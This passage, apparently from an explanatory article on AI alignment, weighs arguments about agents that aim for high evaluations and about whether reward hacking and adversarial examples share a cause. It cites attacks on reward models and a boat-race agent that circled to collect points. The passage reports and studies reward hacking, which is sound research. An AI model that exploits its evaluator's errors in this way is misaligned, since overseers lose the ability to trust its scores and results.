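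Defenders reply that values can be slightly wrong without being dangerous, because the agent isn't looking for flaws in them. A person can love a friend without having a perfect definition of friendship. An agent that aims for a high evaluation, by contrast, can go badly wrong if the evaluator greatly overrates a single plan. Critics doubt this difference is real, because a capable agent will pursue a slightly wrong value just as hard as a correct one. The disagreement is partly about how values generalise, and no experiment has settled it.

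Another objection is that the distinction is hard to define, because any agent that compares plans and picks the best is using some kind of evaluator. Defenders distinguish an agent whose goal is a high evaluation from one that gets a high evaluation only as a by-product of pursuing something else. One test is to imagine offering the agent the plan it would rate highest of all possible plans. An agent that aims for high ratings would want to carry it out at once, while one that aims at diamonds would suspect that the plan had won by exploiting a mistake in the evaluation.

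Defenders also point out that people usually weigh only a few plans at a time, and that a realistic agent could do the same. This reduces the risk: in the earlier example of a heavy-tailed proxy, an agent that picked the best of three candidates would have only about a 0.3% chance of meeting an answer with an undeserved bonus, far less than an agent that considered 1,000. But a very capable agent's three plans would have to be unusually good, and the process that produced them would already have done a lot of selecting. People, too, fall for scams and join cults without trying to fool themselves.

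### Which arguments need a shared mechanism?

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires only that, in both reward hacking and adversarial examples, a search for high scores can reach an evaluator's errors. It would apply even to a simple linear score, which has no superposition or non-robust features. Their advice to make reward models adversarially robust requires more, because it helps only if methods that stop attacks also prevent the errors that policies exploit.

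FAR.AI's argument depends more on a shared cause, because the failures of Go programs and image classifiers are evidence about reward models only if they reflect a weakness common to trained networks. Researchers have since attacked reward models directly, so the argument now depends less on that analogy. The nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers is better evidence about reward models than any result from Go.

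The reply about labels doesn't depend on a shared mechanism, but it is less convincing if there is one. If policies exploit a few broad errors, such as a preference for long answers, raters have only those few to correct. If policies exploit the kind of errors that attackers find in classifiers, there may be too many to correct one at a time. Evidence that reward hacking and adversarial examples have different causes would therefore strengthen the reply, except for errors that the raters share.

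The argument about an agent's aims doesn't depend on a shared mechanism, or even on the evaluator being a neural network. An agent that aimed to win the boat race would have had no reason to go in circles, even though the game counted its points correctly.
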